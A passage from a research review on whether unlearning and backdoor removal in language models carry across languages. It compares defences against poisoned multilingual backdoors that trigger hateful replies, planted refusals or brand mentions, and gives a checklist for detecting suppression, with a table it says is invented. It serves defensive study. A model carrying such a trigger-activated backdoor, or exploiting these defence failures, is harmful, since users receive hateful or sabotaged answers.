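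Their better evidence comes from reversing the change. They made a copy of the model forget some other authors and recorded how its hidden states shifted on English questions about those authors. Subtracting this shift from the original unlearned model's hidden states recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The shift came from questions about other people, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. Subtracting the same English shift also restored some answers in other languages, especially Chinese.

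These recovery rates are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention using the same questions whose answers they wanted to recover. The method is also impractical as an attack, because computing the shift requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly.

Xiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which brief fine-tuning restored facts that a model had unlearned. There seems to be no published test of whether fine-tuning in one language also restores them in another. This matters because a company may later fine-tune such a model on ordinary data in a new language.

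Asking in another language often recovers a fact, as the Chinese results for Qwen show, but this doesn't prove that unlearning only suppressed the fact. Qwen had also learned the facts in Chinese, so unlearning in English might have left a separate Chinese association untouched. Requesting an answer in a different language from the question doesn't seem to help recover facts. When Shao and colleagues tried it, the average score on the forgotten facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024, probably because switching languages makes the task harder.

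### Defences against a translated backdoor

The only direct evidence on removing a backdoor that crosses languages comes from He and colleagues, who tested four defences on the BLOOM model with poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data:

- ONION deletes words that another language model finds out of place in the input.
- Clean fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further on ordinary examples.
- BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal activity that cause bad answers, then trains the model to answer well despite them.
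- CleanGen compares the model's choice of each token with that of a reference model, and replaces tokens that the backdoored model finds far more likely.

The table shows average attack success over the twelve languages, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the results for each language:

| Defence | Hateful reply | Refusal in English | Refusal in the language of the request | Brand mention |
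|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| ONION (without Chinese) | 51.9 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 41.4 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 49.7 |
| BEEAR | 54.7 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| CleanGen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

ONION's figures leave out Chinese, where the attack was very successful, so they make the defence look slightly better than it was. Without Chinese, the undefended rate for the hateful reply is 58.8%, so ONION lowered it by about seven points. On GPT-4o with ONION, the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time on average for the French backdoor and 82.9% for the Chinese one.

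Clean fine-tuning failed even though the researchers used 500 clean examples in each of the twelve languages, including the poisoned ones. The model still gave the hateful reply to 100% of Spanish and Indonesian requests with the trigger. The reply became less common in languages the backdoor had spread to, falling from 92.3% to 58.8% in Chinese and from 95.0% to 74.8% in English. A developer who tested only in Chinese could therefore overestimate how well the defence worked.

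The clean examples probably failed because they didn't contain the trigger, so they never contradicted the learned link between the trigger and a hateful reply. Similarly, after the insecure-code models were trained on ordinary conversations, they still showed a trace of misalignment when the coding cue was present. Examples that combine the trigger with a good answer should work better, but the developer would need to know the trigger to write them.

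BEEAR cut English refusals from 82.3% to 1.8% on Russian requests but only from 99.8% to 90.3% on Spanish ones. He et al. used the data BEEAR's developers recommended but don't say which languages it covers, so it is hard to tell whether language coverage explains the difference.

CleanGen worked well in every language, but it needs a trustworthy reference model. He and colleagues used another copy of BLOOM, tuned in the same way on clean data, and they point out that a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to use the suspect one. When they used a reference model with a backdoor of its own, CleanGen blocked the hateful reply, but the reference model's refusals appeared on 60.8% of requests with the trigger. CleanGen also filters the output without changing the weights, so the backdoor returns when someone runs the model without CleanGen.

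### From facts to behaviours

A backdoor resembles a taught fact in that both link a particular input to a particular output. So the results on facts give some reason to expect that removing a backdoor in English would weaken it more in Spanish than in Chinese, and that removing it in several languages would work better than removing it in only one. There seems to be no published test that trains a backdoor away in one language and measures it in others.

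Safety training is also a way to remove a behaviour, and training Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller Llama model on English refusals worked well in other languages too. Together with the result on stereotypes, this suggests that broad dispositions, such as weakened refusals or a harmful character, would be easier to remove across languages than separate facts. But similar English training made Zhang and colleagues' Gemma much easier to attack, so a developer can't assume it will work.

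The results on facts can also make removing behaviours look easier than it is. A model can pass many tests of forgetting by giving a wrong answer or none at all, but removing a planted refusal requires getting the model to give a useful answer. A method that teaches it to say "I don't know" would make the refusal worse. Unlearning a fact starts from a list of what to forget, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

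### Checking a removal across languages

A developer who knows the behaviour and can set it off could check its removal as follows:

1. Before removal, measure the behaviour in every supported language, with any trigger in its original form and in translation. Keep a copy of the model.
2. If possible, train a comparison model on the same data without the bad examples. The aim is to match its rate in each language, which may be above zero.
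3. Carry out the removal in several languages and scripts, including the trained language. Include examples of what to keep in as many languages as possible, and leave at least two languages out of the removal data.
4. Repeat the first measurement, with new wordings as well as the original ones. Report each language separately.
5. Test closely related abilities in every language. After removing a refusal about sport, for example, check whether the model still answers sports questions correctly and still refuses harmful requests.
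6. Fine-tune a copy briefly on ordinary data, and another copy on a few examples of the behaviour in one language. See whether the behaviour returns in the other languages, and compare the result with the same training on the comparison model.

The last step is the best check for suppression. Suppose the developer removes the invented Lyon backdoor in French and Spanish, then gives the model 20 backdoor examples in French. These invented figures show how often it refuses requests with the trigger, in per cent:

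| Model | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 99 | 85 |
| After removal | 1 | 2 |
| After removal and 20 French examples | 90 | 70 |
| Comparison model after the same 20 examples | 15 | 5 |

The removal in the second row mostly hid the backdoor, even though it looks completely successful. The backdoor returns much faster than a clean model learns it, and it returns in Spanish without any Spanish examples.

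If a behaviour fails this check, or if nobody can find the trigger, it is safer to go back to the model from before the suspect fine-tuning and repeat the training without the bad data. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and it doesn't require forgetting in one language to carry over to others. It works only if developers know which data to leave out and the backdoor didn't enter during pretraining.
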